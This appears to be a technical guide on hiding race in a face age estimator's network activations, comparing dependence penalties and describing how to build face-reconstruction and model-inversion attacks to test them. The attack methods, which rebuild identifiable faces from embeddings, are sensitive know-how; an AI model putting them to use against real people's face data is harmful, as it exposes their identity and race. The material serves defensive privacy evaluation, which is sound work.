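Vepakomma and colleagues first tested the whole-picture penalty on UTKFace, a dataset of face pictures labelled with age, race and gender. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, to predict all three labels, and applied the penalty to the output of its second stage. They then trained a decoder to rebuild pictures from that output and tested it on held-out pictures. The rebuilt faces were recognisable without the penalty, but with it most were unidentifiable and looked like the dataset's average face.

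The network's accuracy was 0.82 with the penalty, while random noise strong enough to prevent reconstruction reduced accuracy to chance. In another comparison, the penalty lowered the distance correlation between pictures and activations from 0.6 to 0.22, with a much smaller loss of accuracy. So the whole-picture version can make faces much harder to rebuild, at least for this decoder, while keeping the classifier useful.

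In the single-attribute version, the team trained the network on two of the three attributes and penalised the distance correlation between its activations and the third attribute. In the reconstructions they published for a network with the penalty on race, the decoder again failed to reproduce the person. The decoder had no race labels, which the team call "the more compelling part" of the experiment, and they infer that the penalty captures "related attributes and invariances".

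The team presents only pictures as evidence and reports no accuracy for predicting race from the activations, with or without the penalty, or for the two attributes the network was still supposed to predict. It is also unclear which layer they penalised, because the text refers to the earlier setting, in the second stage, while the caption mentions a single layer of convolution filters.

The reconstructed faces are ruined altogether, which also suggests that the penalty removed much more than race from the activations. With four equally common groups, a person's race is only 2 bits of information, and a face picture contains vastly more. If the activations had lost only those 2 bits, a decoder could still rebuild the pose, expression, glasses and background, so the pictures should show a recognisable scene with a face of uncertain race.

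This could have several causes. The penalty's weight may have been so high that the network kept little of the picture. Removing race may have required removing skin tone and face shape, which a decoder needs for everything else. The upward bias may also have contributed, because the team's published code uses the uncorrected estimate, which training can lower by discarding unrelated detail. Race may also have been well hidden, but the pictures aren't enough to distinguish protection of race from general damage to the representation.

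A simple control would be to retrain the network with the same penalty weight but with the race labels shuffled among the faces. If the rebuilt faces are just as bad, the damage didn't come from hiding race. A second comparison could use the whole-picture penalty, with its weight set so that the decoder makes the same average error as with the race penalty. If the race penalty is specific, race should be harder to predict from the activations of the network trained with it than from those of the network trained with the whole-picture penalty, while age and gender should be no harder to predict.

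The team didn't try to hide gender, "since it is a binary class in our dataset". The mathematics doesn't rule out binary attributes. The worked example above uses one, and Shi and colleagues apply their penalty to gender.

### Low distance correlation does not guarantee protection

Z reveals nothing about the attribute if the two are independent, but it can reveal the attribute completely even when their distance correlation is only slightly above 0. Suppose that Z contains 1,000 numbers of pure noise, each with a standard deviation of 1, and one number that is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. An attacker who finds that number can predict the group perfectly, but the distance correlation is only about 0.09 because noise accounts for nearly all of the distance between any two faces. If the second group's number is 0.1 instead of 1, the distance correlation falls to about 0.009, but the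 attacker can still predict the group perfectly.

Such a weak signal is hard to detect in a small batch. A distance correlation of 0.09 corresponds to an R² of 0.008, well within the random error of 0.022 for a batch of 64. Training can still act on the signal because it averages over many batches, but the penalty's effect weakens as the number that reveals the attribute shrinks.

Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, showed the same weakness with real networks. They trained a network on celebrity faces so that its output had a low distance correlation with the input picture but still let a decoder rebuild the picture. The distance correlation was as low as in a network trained only to minimise it. They conclude that a flexible network can keep information in the "blind spots" of the measure.

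Pasquini and colleagues trained their network together with the decoder, which pushed it to do this. Their attack assumes a malicious server that steers the client's training through the signals it sends back. An honest developer who trains the network in one place doesn't face that threat, and nothing in the NoPeek loss favours a representation that a decoder can read. They write that the penalty seems to offer reasonable security against a passive adversary, which includes a server operator who only studies what the client sends.

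But an honest developer's task loss can have a similar effect. Recognition needs information about identity, and identity determines race, so training pushes the network to keep information about race while lowering the distance correlation. A faint, consistent race signal satisfies both. The objection matters less for the age estimator, which doesn't have to keep identity, although it may still use race to interpret signs of ageing.

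In either case, the developer can't use the penalty's value as evidence of protection. The only way to measure how much remains readable is to train new attackers after the network is finished. Adding a little noise to the activations would also help against very faint signals. If every number receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, an attacker who relies on a single number that differs by 0.1 between groups is right only 54% of the time. But an attacker can average the noise away if many numbers contain the same signal.

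### Deep Fair Learning

Shi and colleagues developed their method to make classifiers treat groups alike rather than to protect privacy, but their penalty acts on the representation in the same way. In the revised version of 2026, the main loss is

task loss + λ · V²(S, Z) − μ · V²(target, Z)

The target is what the network has to predict, such as whether a person is smiling, and λ and μ are weights. The last term encourages the representation to stay informative about the target. Both V² terms use the corrected estimate.

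V², unlike R², can be reduced without hiding anything. Dividing every number in Z by 10 also divides V² by 10, but the next layer can multiply the numbers by 10 again. The term for the target discourages this, because shrinking Z reduces that term too. In a test on written biographies, leaving the target term out lowered accuracy only from 78.1% to 77.9%, so the problem may be small in practice. A developer can avoid it by using the normalised R².

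#### Hiding an attribute within each class

In a second version of the penalty, Shi and colleagues measure dependence separately within each target class and combine the results. Suppose the task is to recognise wavy hair, and more women than men have it. The ordinary penalty works against the task, because any representation that reveals the hair also reveals something about gender. The class-conditional penalty allows this indirect information about gender and penalises only differences between the representations of men and women with the same type of hair.

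The class-conditional version protects privacy less, because an attacker can still infer as much about gender as the hair reveals. It suits an age estimator whose users differ in age between racial groups, since age will unavoidably reveal something about race. Age in years has no classes, but Huang and Liu describe a version that gives more weight to faces with similar target values, so the developer wouldn't have to sort ages into bands. They apply it to a network's predictions, not to its representation.

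Rare classes get little protection because a class's weight grows roughly with the fourth power of its share of the batch, and a class with fewer than four faces in the batch gets no weight. If 90% of faces belong to one class and 10% to the other, the smaller class receives about 0.015% of the total weight. Equal weights would avoid this but give noisier estimates for the rare class.

#### A bound for later classifiers

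Shi and colleagues also prove a limit on what somebody can later compute from the finished representation. Let h be any function of Z from a certain family, let M be a ceiling on its complexity, and let p and q be the shares of the two groups. Then

|mean of h in group 1 − mean of h in group 0| ≤ M / (2pq) · V(S, Z)

If h is an attacker's guess at the group and the two groups are equally large, this limits the attacker's balanced accuracy to 50% plus M · V(S, Z), expressed as a percentage. In the example with 1,000 noisy numbers, V is about 0.053, so perfect accuracy requires an M of at least 9.5. With a lower V, the attacker needs a function that reacts more sharply to small differences, but can still succeed.

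The bound gives no usable limit against a neural network, because a developer doesn't know the M of an attacker's network. Yes-or-no decisions also fall outside the family of functions the bound covers, which adds an error term. The team didn't calculate the bound for their trained networks.

#### Results on celebrity faces

The image experiments used CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity pictures. An already trained ResNet-18 turned each picture into 512 numbers, and the team used the class-conditional penalty to train a smaller network that transformed these into a new representation of the same length. Then they froze the representation, discarded the original classifier and trained a new one for the same task without a penalty.

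The table gives two of their measures, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The accuracy gap combines, across classes, the differences between men and women in the share of faces classified correctly. The score gap is the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of the classifier's scores for men and for women. An attacker who sees only the score can guess gender by splitting the scores where this difference is largest, with a balanced accuracy of 50% plus half the gap. The last column gives this accuracy.

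| Task | Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Score gap | Gender from the score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | No penalty | 85.0% | 26.7 | 49.7 | 74.9% |
| Young | Penalty | 79.5% | 2.4 | 11.1 | 55.5% |
| Young | Penalty, new classifier | 79.1% | 4.9 | 13.0 | 56.5% |
| Wavy hair | No penalty | 83.5% | 29.1 | 48.1 | 74.1% |
| Wavy hair | Penalty | 80.1% | 3.5 | 18.0 | 59.0% |
| Wavy hair | Penalty, new classifier | 79.5% | 5.5 | 19.5 | 59.8% |

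The penalty removed most of the difference between men and women and lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points. Almost all of the benefit remained when a new classifier replaced the old one, which suggests that the penalty changed the representation and not only the classifier trained with it.

The results are much weaker evidence of privacy. The new classifiers learned to predict youth or wavy hair, and the team reports no attacker trained to predict gender. A single score still predicts gender with a balanced accuracy of 55% to 60%, above the near-chance limit of 52.5% for two groups. An attacker with all 512 numbers could do better, perhaps much better. Some of this leakage is expected because the class-conditional penalty allows any gender information that the target itself reveals.

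Hiding several attributes together was harder than hiding one. When the team penalised gender, black hair and pale skin together, the score gap between men and women on the "young" task was 23.3, compared with 11.1 when they penalised gender alone. On the "wavy hair" task, the gap was 29.4, compared with 18.0.

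## Other penalties that need no trained attacker

Distance correlation is only one way to measure how much a representation depends on race. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, wrote a general loss for hiding a sensitive attribute S while keeping a target Y:

L = α · C(X, Z) + β · D(S, Z) + γ · E(Y, Z)

C is the error in rebuilding the input X from the representation Z, D is a measure of dependence, and E is the error on the task. For the age estimator, α can be 0 because nobody needs to rebuild the image. The methods below differ mainly in their choice of D.

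### HSIC and its link to distance correlation

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares faces by similarity instead of distance. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two items. *FairSplit* (2026), a method for fair classification, uses a Gaussian kernel for representations of length q:

k(z, z′) = exp(−|z − z′|² / (2σ²q))

The score is 1 for identical representations and approaches 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. For the attribute, *FairSplit* takes the inner product of the one-hot codes, which is 1 for two faces from the same group and 0 otherwise. Put the scores for all pairs of faces into two tables, K for the representations and L for the attribute. The batch estimate, as *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (2022) gives it, is then

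HSIC = tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

The matrix H centres a table exactly as in the distance correlation calculation. The trace, tr, then adds up the products of matching entries in the two centred tables.

The squared distance covariance V² is a special case. Take the kernel

k(z, z′) = ½ (|z| + |z′| − |z − z′|)

Centring removes |z| and |z′|, because each is constant along a row or a column, and leaves −½ times the centred distance. If both kernels have this form, every product is a quarter of the corresponding product of centred distances. V² therefore equals 4 · HSIC when both penalties divide by n², so choosing between them means choosing a kernel.

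Like distance correlation, HSIC has a population value of 0 only when the two variables are independent, provided both kernels are "characteristic", meaning that different distributions always have different average scores. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and for a categorical attribute such as race, the inner product of one-hot codes is enough.

### Maximum mean discrepancy between groups

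For two groups, a developer can also compare their representations directly. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = (mean score within group 0) + (mean score within group 1) − 2 × (mean score between groups)

MMD² falls to 0 when faces from different groups are as similar as faces from the same group. For two groups that make up shares p and q of the batch, HSIC with one-hot codes equals 2p²q² · MMD² if HSIC is divided by n², where n is the batch size. For two equal groups, this is one eighth of MMD². For four equal groups, HSIC is the sum of MMD² over all six pairs of groups, divided by 64. With balanced batches, the two penalties are therefore equivalent for race, apart from the constant factor. With a 90/10 split between two groups, the factor drops from 0.125 to 0.016, so HSIC is a much weaker penalty. For age in years, HSIC is the better choice because MMD would require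 dividing the ages into groups.

The bandwidth determines what both penalties detect. The table gives MMD² for a representation consisting of a single number, in two cases where an attacker can identify the group perfectly.

| Bandwidth σ | One group at 0, the other at 1 | One group split between −1 and 1, the other at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.00007 |

With a large bandwidth, the penalty acts almost entirely on differences between group means and has almost no effect on differences in spread. With a very small bandwidth, each face counts as similar only to itself, so MMD² stays the same however training moves the representations and provides no useful training signal. If the bandwidth is fixed, the network can also lower the penalty by shrinking all representations, as with V².

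A common remedy is to set the bandwidth σ to the median distance between faces, as Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti do in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (2021). Averaging kernels with several bandwidths makes the penalty less dependent on any one bandwidth.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, object that MMD can be large merely because two groups differ in variance. They prefer a penalty that takes the logarithm of each of the three mean scores, and report better fairness with it on four tabular datasets and one image dataset. But they apply it to predictions. Their objection matters less for privacy, because a difference in spread alone can fully reveal the sensitive attribute, as it does in the right-hand column above.

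### Rate-distortion maximisation

FaRM (fairness-aware rate maximisation), which Chowdhury and Chaturvedi introduced in 2022 for text representations, uses neither distances nor kernels. Its basic quantity is the coding rate, where Z is now a table with one column for each of n representations of length d:

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + d/(nε²) · Z Zᵀ)

This is roughly the number of bits needed to store one representation with an error of at most ε. It grows as the representations spread out in more directions. R(Z | S) is the average of the rates within each group, weighted by group size. Without a target task, FaRM maximises

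R(Z | S) − λ · |R(Z) − b|

where b is a chosen overall rate. With a task, the classifier's loss replaces the second term. The average within groups can never exceed the overall rate, and the two are equal only if Z Zᵀ, averaged over faces, is the same in every group. Raising the rate within groups while holding the overall rate steady therefore pushes all groups to spread out in the same directions.

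Equal averages of Z Zᵀ don't guarantee that Z hides the group. Suppose Z is a single number, −1 for everyone in one group and 1 for everyone in the other. The average square is 1 in both groups, so the two rates are equal, but the sign reveals the group. Small batches are also a problem, because a balanced batch of 64 faces has only 16 from each of four groups, too few to estimate how 512 numbers vary together. Besides λ and b, the developer has to choose ε, which determines how much small variations count.

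### A variational bound on mutual information

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, penalise an upper bound on the mutual information between Z and S. Their encoder adds random noise, so each picture x has a distribution of possible representations, q(z | x). The bound is

I(Z; S) ≤ E KL[q(z | x) ‖ q(z)] − E log p(x | z, s) − H(X | S)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is large if a picture's representation differs clearly from those of other pictures. The second term is the error of a decoder that rebuilds the picture from Z and the attribute label. The last term depends only on the data, so it does not affect training.

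The first term pushes the encoder to discard information, and the second pushes it to keep what the decoder needs. The decoder gets the race label separately, so the encoder can discard race without making the reconstruction worse. The decoder is also trained, but with the encoder rather than against it. To estimate the first term, the team compares the distributions of every pair of pictures in a batch, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the batch size.

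If this method worked perfectly on faces, an attacker could still reconstruct the pose, glasses and background, but not race. That would be much closer to attribute-specific protection than the ruined faces in the NoPeek experiment. The method is therefore a poor choice for anyone who wants to prevent reconstruction altogether.

Moyer and colleagues tested the penalty on Adult, a census dataset of 45,222 people, by predicting income while hiding gender. New attackers, trained after the encoder was finished, predicted gender with these accuracies:

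| Method | Gender | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the larger group | 67.5% | 75.2% |
| Autoencoder with an MMD penalty | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| Training against a mock attacker | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| Variational bound | 77.6% | 84.2% |

The bound clearly worked best, but the representations still leaked gender. The team did not test it on faces. The developer can't calculate from the loss how many bits remain, because nobody knows H(X | S) for pictures, and a decoder that produces blurred faces makes the bound loose. The developer also has to tune the penalty's weight and design a decoder good enough for the data.

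### The closed-form kernel encoder and its trade-off curve

Training by gradient descent can settle on a poor solution even when the penalty is sound. Sadeghi and colleagues avoid this by restricting the encoder to a family for which they can calculate the best solution directly. Each number in Z is a weighted sum of the kernel similarities between a new face and the training faces. They maximise

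(1 − λ) · Dep(Z, Y) − λ · Dep(Z, S)

Dep(Z, S) adds up the squared covariances between each number in Z and a set of functions of S. It is a simplified HSIC that applies a kernel to the attribute but not to the representation. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute kernel tables for the inputs, the targets and the attribute (K_X, K_Y and K_S).
2. Form the matrix (1 − λ) H K_Y H − λ H K_S H, which rewards directions that help the task and penalises those that reveal S.
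3. Solve an eigenvalue problem with this matrix and K_X, and use the solutions with non-negative eigenvalues as the encoder. Their number gives the length of Z.

A constraint keeps the numbers in Z nearly uncorrelated, each with a variance close to 1, so the encoder can't lower Dep(Z, S) by shrinking them.

Repeating this for values of λ from 0 to almost 1 produces a trade-off curve between task accuracy and dependence on S. If a neural network with the same inputs falls well below the curve, its training is probably at fault, since a better compromise is possible with the same data.

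On CelebA, Sadeghi and colleagues started from 256 numbers that a ResNet-18 had computed for each picture. The task was to recognise high cheekbones, and the sensitive attribute combined gender and age into four classes. Their curve was better than the curves for a network trained by gradient descent with an HSIC penalty and for networks trained against mock attackers. They attribute the HSIC network's weaker result to gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to find the best solution. However, they measured how much predictions differed between groups, not an attacker's success.

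The main weakness of Dep is that it uses Z itself and not functions of Z, so for a categorical attribute it compares only group means. It is 0 in the example where one group is split between −1 and 1 and the other is at 0, although an attacker can tell the two groups apart perfectly. The team argues that Dep captures all dependence if Z and the functions of S are jointly close to a normal distribution. That assumption is hard to accept for race, because a function of four categories takes at most four values.

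Recognising cheekbones needs so little information that the representation Z was a single number, so the experiment provides little evidence about identity. The computation needed for the exact solution grows with the cube of the number of training faces. An approximation with 1,000 random features made the method practical for CelebA. The developer has to choose the bandwidths, the number of features and the strength of a regularisation term.

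### The privacy funnel and its deep version

The methods so far mostly preserve a chosen task. The privacy funnel instead preserves as much information about the data as possible, subject to a limit on leakage:

maximise I(X; Z) subject to I(S; Z) ≤ r

In practice, developers maximise I(X; Z) − α · I(S; Z). Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel (2024), in *Deep Privacy Funnel Model*, apply this to face recognition, with X as the embedding from a finished ArcFace or AdaFace network. The weight α has to be above 1. Since Z is computed from X alone, I(X; Z) = I(S; Z) + I(X; Z | S), and the objective becomes

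I(X; Z | S) − (α − 1) · I(S; Z)

With α below 1, revealing race would raise the score, because race is also information about the face.

No formula gives these quantities for real embeddings, so the deep variational privacy funnel (DVPF) estimates most of them with trained networks:

- **Information kept:** a decoder rebuilds X from Z.
- **Leakage, discriminative version:** a classifier predicts S from Z, which makes it a mock attacker.
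- **Leakage, generative version:** a second decoder rebuilds X from Z and S, as in the bound of Moyer and colleagues.
- **Remaining divergences:** further networks learn to tell samples of two distributions apart, and their outputs give an estimate of the divergence.

Only one term has an exact formula, the divergence between the encoder's normal distribution, with means μᵢ and variances σᵢ², and a standard normal distribution:

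½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²)

Training alternates between six steps. The generative version needs no race classifier, but DVPF as a whole still has the complications of training networks against each other.

Razeghi and colleagues also point out that I(S; Z) ≤ I(X; Z) for any attribute computed from X, including one that the defender never considered. An attacker can therefore learn little about any such attribute from a representation that contains little information about X. But the funnel is designed to maximise I(X; Z), so this bound offers little protection for attributes other than S.

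### Training against an attribute classifier

In standard adversarial training, the encoder learns to make the mock attacker give the true label a low probability. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, change the encoder's goal. Their encoder minimises

task loss + α · KL(mock attacker's output ‖ uniform distribution)

It therefore tries to make the mock attacker assign every group the same probability, which maximises the entropy of the output. If the true group is the first of three, the standard loss rates the outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) as equally good, but the first still contains information about the group. The encoder's new term also needs no race labels, so the encoder can learn from unlabelled faces, although the mock attacker still needs labelled ones.

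The gain arises because the mock attacker is always imperfect during training. If it always gave the correct probabilities, both versions would give the encoder the same average penalty, −H(S | Z). In an example with one weight each for the encoder, the mock attacker and the task classifier, Roy and Boddeti show that standard training can circle around the solution without reaching it, because the encoder and the mock attacker keep adjusting to each other's last update. The maximum-entropy version converged in the same example.

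Another test of the method used Extended Yale B, which has pictures of 38 people lit from five directions. The task was to identify the person and hide the lighting. A new attacker predicted the lighting with 40.2% accuracy, compared with 57% for standard adversarial training, and identification accuracy was 89% for both. Guessing among five equally common directions would be 20% accurate, so the representation still contained much of the lighting information.

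Convergence in a three-weight example doesn't guarantee convergence in a deep network. In *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, Klein and Nabi (2025) write that the task classifier and the mock attacker often learn at different speeds, which weakens the protection. Moyer and colleagues found that standard adversarial training got stuck at a point where the mock attacker failed to predict the attribute but a new attacker predicted it easily.

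On the Adult dataset, Roy and Boddeti report that an attacker predicted gender with 67.7% accuracy after standard adversarial training and 65.5% after their own version, both close to the 67.5% from always guessing the larger group. Moyer and colleagues measured 88.8% for the same standard method, a gap of 21 points, which is larger than most differences between methods. They couldn't reproduce the method's published results and suspect that their attacker was stronger.

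### Lower HSIC did not stop model inversion

In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (July 2026), Torp, Smith and Breuer tested a defence that penalises HSIC between the whole picture and the activations. They tested it against model inversion, in which an attacker who has the finished network uses it to generate faces of people in its training data. Attack accuracy is the share of generated faces that a separate network assigns to the right person. The table gives results for a ResNet-152 trained to recognise 530 celebrities, with HSIC measured after each of its four blocks.

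| Defence | HSIC after blocks 1 to 4 | Recognition accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7, 72.3, 72.7, 72.7 | 95.8% | 88.2% |
| HSIC penalty, usual settings | 73.7, 73.7, 73.7, 73.6 | 92.8% | 78.0% |
| HSIC penalty, new settings | 2.2, 1.3, 9.3, 71.8 | 94.0% | 81.5% |
| Retraining only the later layers | 71.7, 72.5, 72.9, 72.6 | 91.1% | 19.0% |

With its usual settings, the penalty didn't lower HSIC. With new settings, it lowered HSIC in the first three blocks, but in a test on 75 of the 530 people, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Retraining only the later layers of an existing network stopped most attacks without lowering HSIC. Torp and colleagues conclude that reducing dependence does not itself protect against this attack. They believe the successful defences worked because the network relied on patterns that help with classification but that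 people can't perceive.

The result does not show that an HSIC penalty on race fails. The penalty covered the whole picture, and the attacker wanted faces from the training data, not the race of a user whose activations reach a server. The network also had to recognise the 530 people, so it had to keep information that distinguishes them.

HSIC was 9.3 after the third block and 71.8 after the fourth, even though the fourth block computes its output only from the third block's output and so can't add information about the picture. The third block's output must have contained the information in a form that barely affected HSIC. This part of the result does carry over to S, where race information could remain in such a form despite a penalty. A low HSIC is therefore no better evidence of protection than a low distance correlation.

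### Choosing a penalty

For the age estimator, distance covariance with one-hot race codes is a sensible starting point because it has no bandwidth to tune. If new attackers still succeed, HSIC is worth trying next because a smaller bandwidth makes it more sensitive to fine differences between groups. The developer can apply the kernel encoder to a finished network's activations to see roughly what compromise is possible. Maximum-entropy training is most attractive when few faces have race labels. The developer should test every candidate against the same new attackers.

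| Method | What it detects | What to tune | Extra networks in training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | Any dependence | Weight | None | Faint signals barely affect it |
| HSIC | Any dependence, with suitable kernels | Weight, bandwidth | None | A poor bandwidth hides differences |
| MMD | Any difference between groups, with a suitable kernel | Weight, bandwidth | None | Needs groups, so ages need bands |
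| FaRM | Differences in the average of Z Zᵀ | Weight, overall rate, permitted error | None | Can miss groups with opposite means |
| Variational bound | Any dependence, through an upper bound | Weight, noise, decoder | Decoder | Loose if the decoder is poor |
| Kernel encoder | Differences in group means | Trade-off weight, bandwidths, regularisation | None | Can miss differences in spread |
| DVPF | Any dependence, through estimates | Leakage weight, several networks | Decoders, discriminators and, in one version, an attribute classifier | Complicated alternating training |
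| Maximum-entropy training | Whatever the mock attacker can learn | Weight, mock attacker, learning speeds | Attribute classifier | New attackers may succeed where the mock attacker failed |

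## Building the image reconstruction test

The specification for the age estimator requires that a classifier be unable to identify a user's race from faces that an attacker rebuilds without race labels. Whether a network passes depends heavily on the data, access and software that the tester gives the attacker.

### What the attacker holds

Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, sort reconstruction attackers by what they know about the layers that run on the phone:

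- A white-box attacker has the design and weights of the layers.
- A black-box attacker can only run pictures through the layers and record the representations.
- A query-free attacker has neither, and must build an imitation of the layers from captured representations.

White-box and black-box attackers can both run public face pictures through the layers to collect as many pairs of pictures and representations as they want.

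The operator of the age estimator's server probably has the network's weights, since one company trains both halves of the network. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes white-box access as the worst case for the same reason. Someone who steals templates may only be able to query the network, unless the system uses a public one.

A developer should test the white-box attacker first. This requires nothing extra, because the developer already has the weights, and a defence that holds only against black-box attackers depends on keeping the weights secret. A black-box attacker, who lacks the weights, can't calculate which change to a picture would bring its representation closer to the target. For this case, Qiu and colleagues use a search that tries many random changes and moves in the direction of the successful ones.

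### Data, controls and budget

The specification keeps the test people out of all training data. Otherwise, the decoder could match the input to a person in its training data and reproduce a memorised face. Lei and colleagues split a training set into two halves, adapted the network on one and trained their decoder on the other. For faces, the split has to be by person, not by picture. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) add a third group in *From Measurement to Mitigation*. In their tests of identity leakage, they trained on 320 people, chose all settings on another 80, and tested on 80 more without further changes.

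The attacker must train on protected representations, since a decoder trained on the originals may fail on protected ones merely because it has not seen similar values. Lei and colleagues show how large this effect can be by attacking DISCO, a defence that blanks out part of the activations. Their reconstructions had a similarity of 0.32 to the original pictures when the attack ignored the blanking, and 0.76 when it left out the channels with unusually small values.

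In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) trained their attack on protected embeddings from the start. One of the schemes they attacked, MLP-Hash, passes each embedding through a network with random weights. With MLP-Hash, an average of 66% of the rebuilt faces matched the right person across four recognition networks, compared with 83% without it. They used the same random weights for everybody, although the scheme is meant to give each user their own. Race removal also applies the same transformation to everybody, so an attacker can learn it the same way.

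The specification also requires the attack to work on the unprotected network, and results from George and colleagues show why. They ran four kinds of attack on embeddings from a face recognition network, and 67% to 100% of the rebuilt faces matched the right person. The same attacks almost always failed on four general-purpose image networks. Removing identity information from these networks' embeddings barely changed the success rates, but that is little evidence about the effect of the removal, because the attacks had already failed without it. For the age estimator, the right control is the same network trained without the race penalty.

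The tester should give the attacks on both networks the same number of training pairs, training steps, starting points and settings to try. Within these limits, the tester should tune the attack separately for each network, since settings that suit the unprotected network may not suit the protected one.

If the attack uses a face generator, the test needs one more control. A generator draws a face of some race even when the representation contains no information about race, so a rebuilt face can show the right race by chance. To measure how often this happens, the tester should also give the attacker representations that belong to other people.

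### Decoders trained on pixel error

The simplest attack is a decoder that learns to turn representations into pictures by reducing the difference between each rebuilt pixel and the original. If training uses the squared difference, the best possible output is the average of all pictures that fit the representation, weighted by their probability:

x̂(z) = E[X | Z = z]

The decoder's averaging makes the pictures blurry. Suppose skin brightness is 0.8 in one group and 0.4 in another. If the representation leaves both groups equally likely, the decoder produces a brightness of 0.6. If it makes the first group 70% likely, the decoder produces 0.68. The second picture contains information about race, but a viewer would hardly notice the difference. A face that resembles the dataset average, like those from the NoPeek decoder, is therefore weak evidence that race is hidden.

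Lei and colleagues compared such a decoder with their own newer attack on the last layer of CLIP, a widely used image network. The decoder reproduced the layout of the pictures slightly better, with a structural similarity of 0.74 against 0.67. But the attack reproduced their content much better, with a similarity of 0.93 against 0.67 when the rebuilt and original pictures were compared using another image network, DINO. On both measures, 1 means a perfect match.

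A decoder is still worth including because it rebuilds a picture almost instantly and, without a ready-made face generator, is less able to add convincing but made-up details.

### Searching a generator for a matching face

A face generator G turns a list of random numbers, the latent code w, into a realistic face. The attacker can search for the code whose face has nearly the same representation as the target:

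minimise d(f(G(w)), z) + λ · R(w)

Here f is the network under attack, z is the captured representation, d is a distance, and R penalises codes that produce unrealistic faces. The result is sharp because nearly every image the generator can produce is sharp. Qiu and colleagues also adjust the outputs of the generator's internal blocks, starting with those that control the overall shape of the face and ending with those that control fine detail.

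Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffMI*, search a diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. They use a finished model and don't train anything for the particular target:

1. Collect 1,000 random codes that produce detectable faces.
2. Choose the three whose faces have embeddings most similar to the target.
3. Adjust these codes in small steps, at most 100 times each.
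4. Stop once the similarity is as high as the highest found between two real pictures of one person.

Stopping early matters because further adjustment tends to add patterns that fool the attacked network without making the face look more like the person.

Wang and colleagues compared the rebuilt faces with other pictures of the same people, using four recognition networks, including the one under attack. On the LFW dataset, when the target was ArcFace, the rebuilt faces matched in 94.7% of comparisons, compared with 79.2% for MAP²V, an earlier search method. Random faces from the generator matched 0.06% of the time. For DCTDP and PartialFace, two recognition systems designed to resist this kind of attack, the match rates were 92.9% and 84.4%. Ten volunteers chose the right person from three candidates in about 80% of cases.

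The generator was trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity pictures with an uneven racial mix. The match rate was 93.6% for 20 people from racial minorities and 94.7% for the whole test set. Wang and colleagues attribute the small difference partly to the variety of faces among the starting codes.

Variety among the starting faces matters more if the embedding hides race. The search can then match the embedding without changing the race of the face it starts from, so a mostly white set of starting faces would produce mostly white results. The tester should use a set with equal numbers from each racial group.

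To reconstruct an image from captured activations, Lei and colleagues steer Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, so that the activations of the image being generated move closer to the captured ones. They tested this attack, called DRAG, against NoPeek's penalty on the whole picture. The table gives the DINO similarity for CLIP's last layer.

| Attack | No defence | Strongest NoPeek setting |
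|---|---|---|
| Search over pixels (rMLE, 2019) | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Search with an untrained image network (LM, 2021) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Search in a GAN, an older type of generator (GLASS, 2023) | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| DRAG | 0.93 | 0.81 |

A tester who used only the older attacks would have concluded that the penalty gave strong protection. The test was limited to 30 pictures, only ten of them from a face dataset. The team also added the penalty while adapting an already trained network, whereas Vepakomma and colleagues trained from scratch. Nobody in this comparison tried to hide race alone.

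DRAG's success depends partly on its generator. When Lei and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with a model trained only on bedrooms, the similarity between reconstructed and original images, with no defence in place, fell from 0.93 to 0.72. A good test of face representations therefore needs a generator that can generate faces well.

### Generators that take the embedding as input

Some diffusion models can generate a picture of a person from a face embedding, but only if the embedding comes from the recognition network they were built for. Han and colleagues use one of these models, IPA-FaceID, in a method they call face embedding mapping. They run public pictures through both the target system and IPA-FaceID's own recognition network, then train a small three-layer network to convert the target system's embeddings into the kind IPA-FaceID accepts. The attacker needs only query access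 to the target system. After training, the attack takes 2.6 seconds per picture, compared with 111 seconds for MAP²V.

The team trained on the FFHQ dataset and tested on 1,000 CelebA-HQ pictures of people who were not in the training data. The table gives the average share of rebuilt faces that four other recognition networks accepted as the right person, with thresholds set for a false match rate of 1%. All systems except IR152 include privacy protection.

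| Target system | IPA-FaceID without the mapping | MAP²V | Face embedding mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 6.2% | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| DCTDP | 5.6% | 78.3% | 84.4% |
| PartialFace | 5.5% | 77.2% | 83.9% |
| HFCF | 7.1% | 28.0% | 83.1% |
| MinusFace | 5.3% | 20.2% | 67.6% |

HFCF and MinusFace appear fairly safe against MAP²V but lose most of that protection against the newer attack. The first column is a useful control because it shows how often the generator produces a match when it can't decode the embedding properly.

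Han and colleagues also tested embeddings with missing values. When half the values were missing, an older GAN-based attack began to produce similar faces for different people, while their own attack still recovered the general facial structure. They had trained the mapping on complete embeddings and replaced missing values with zeros, so an attacker who trained on incomplete embeddings would probably do better.

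#### Adding attribute information

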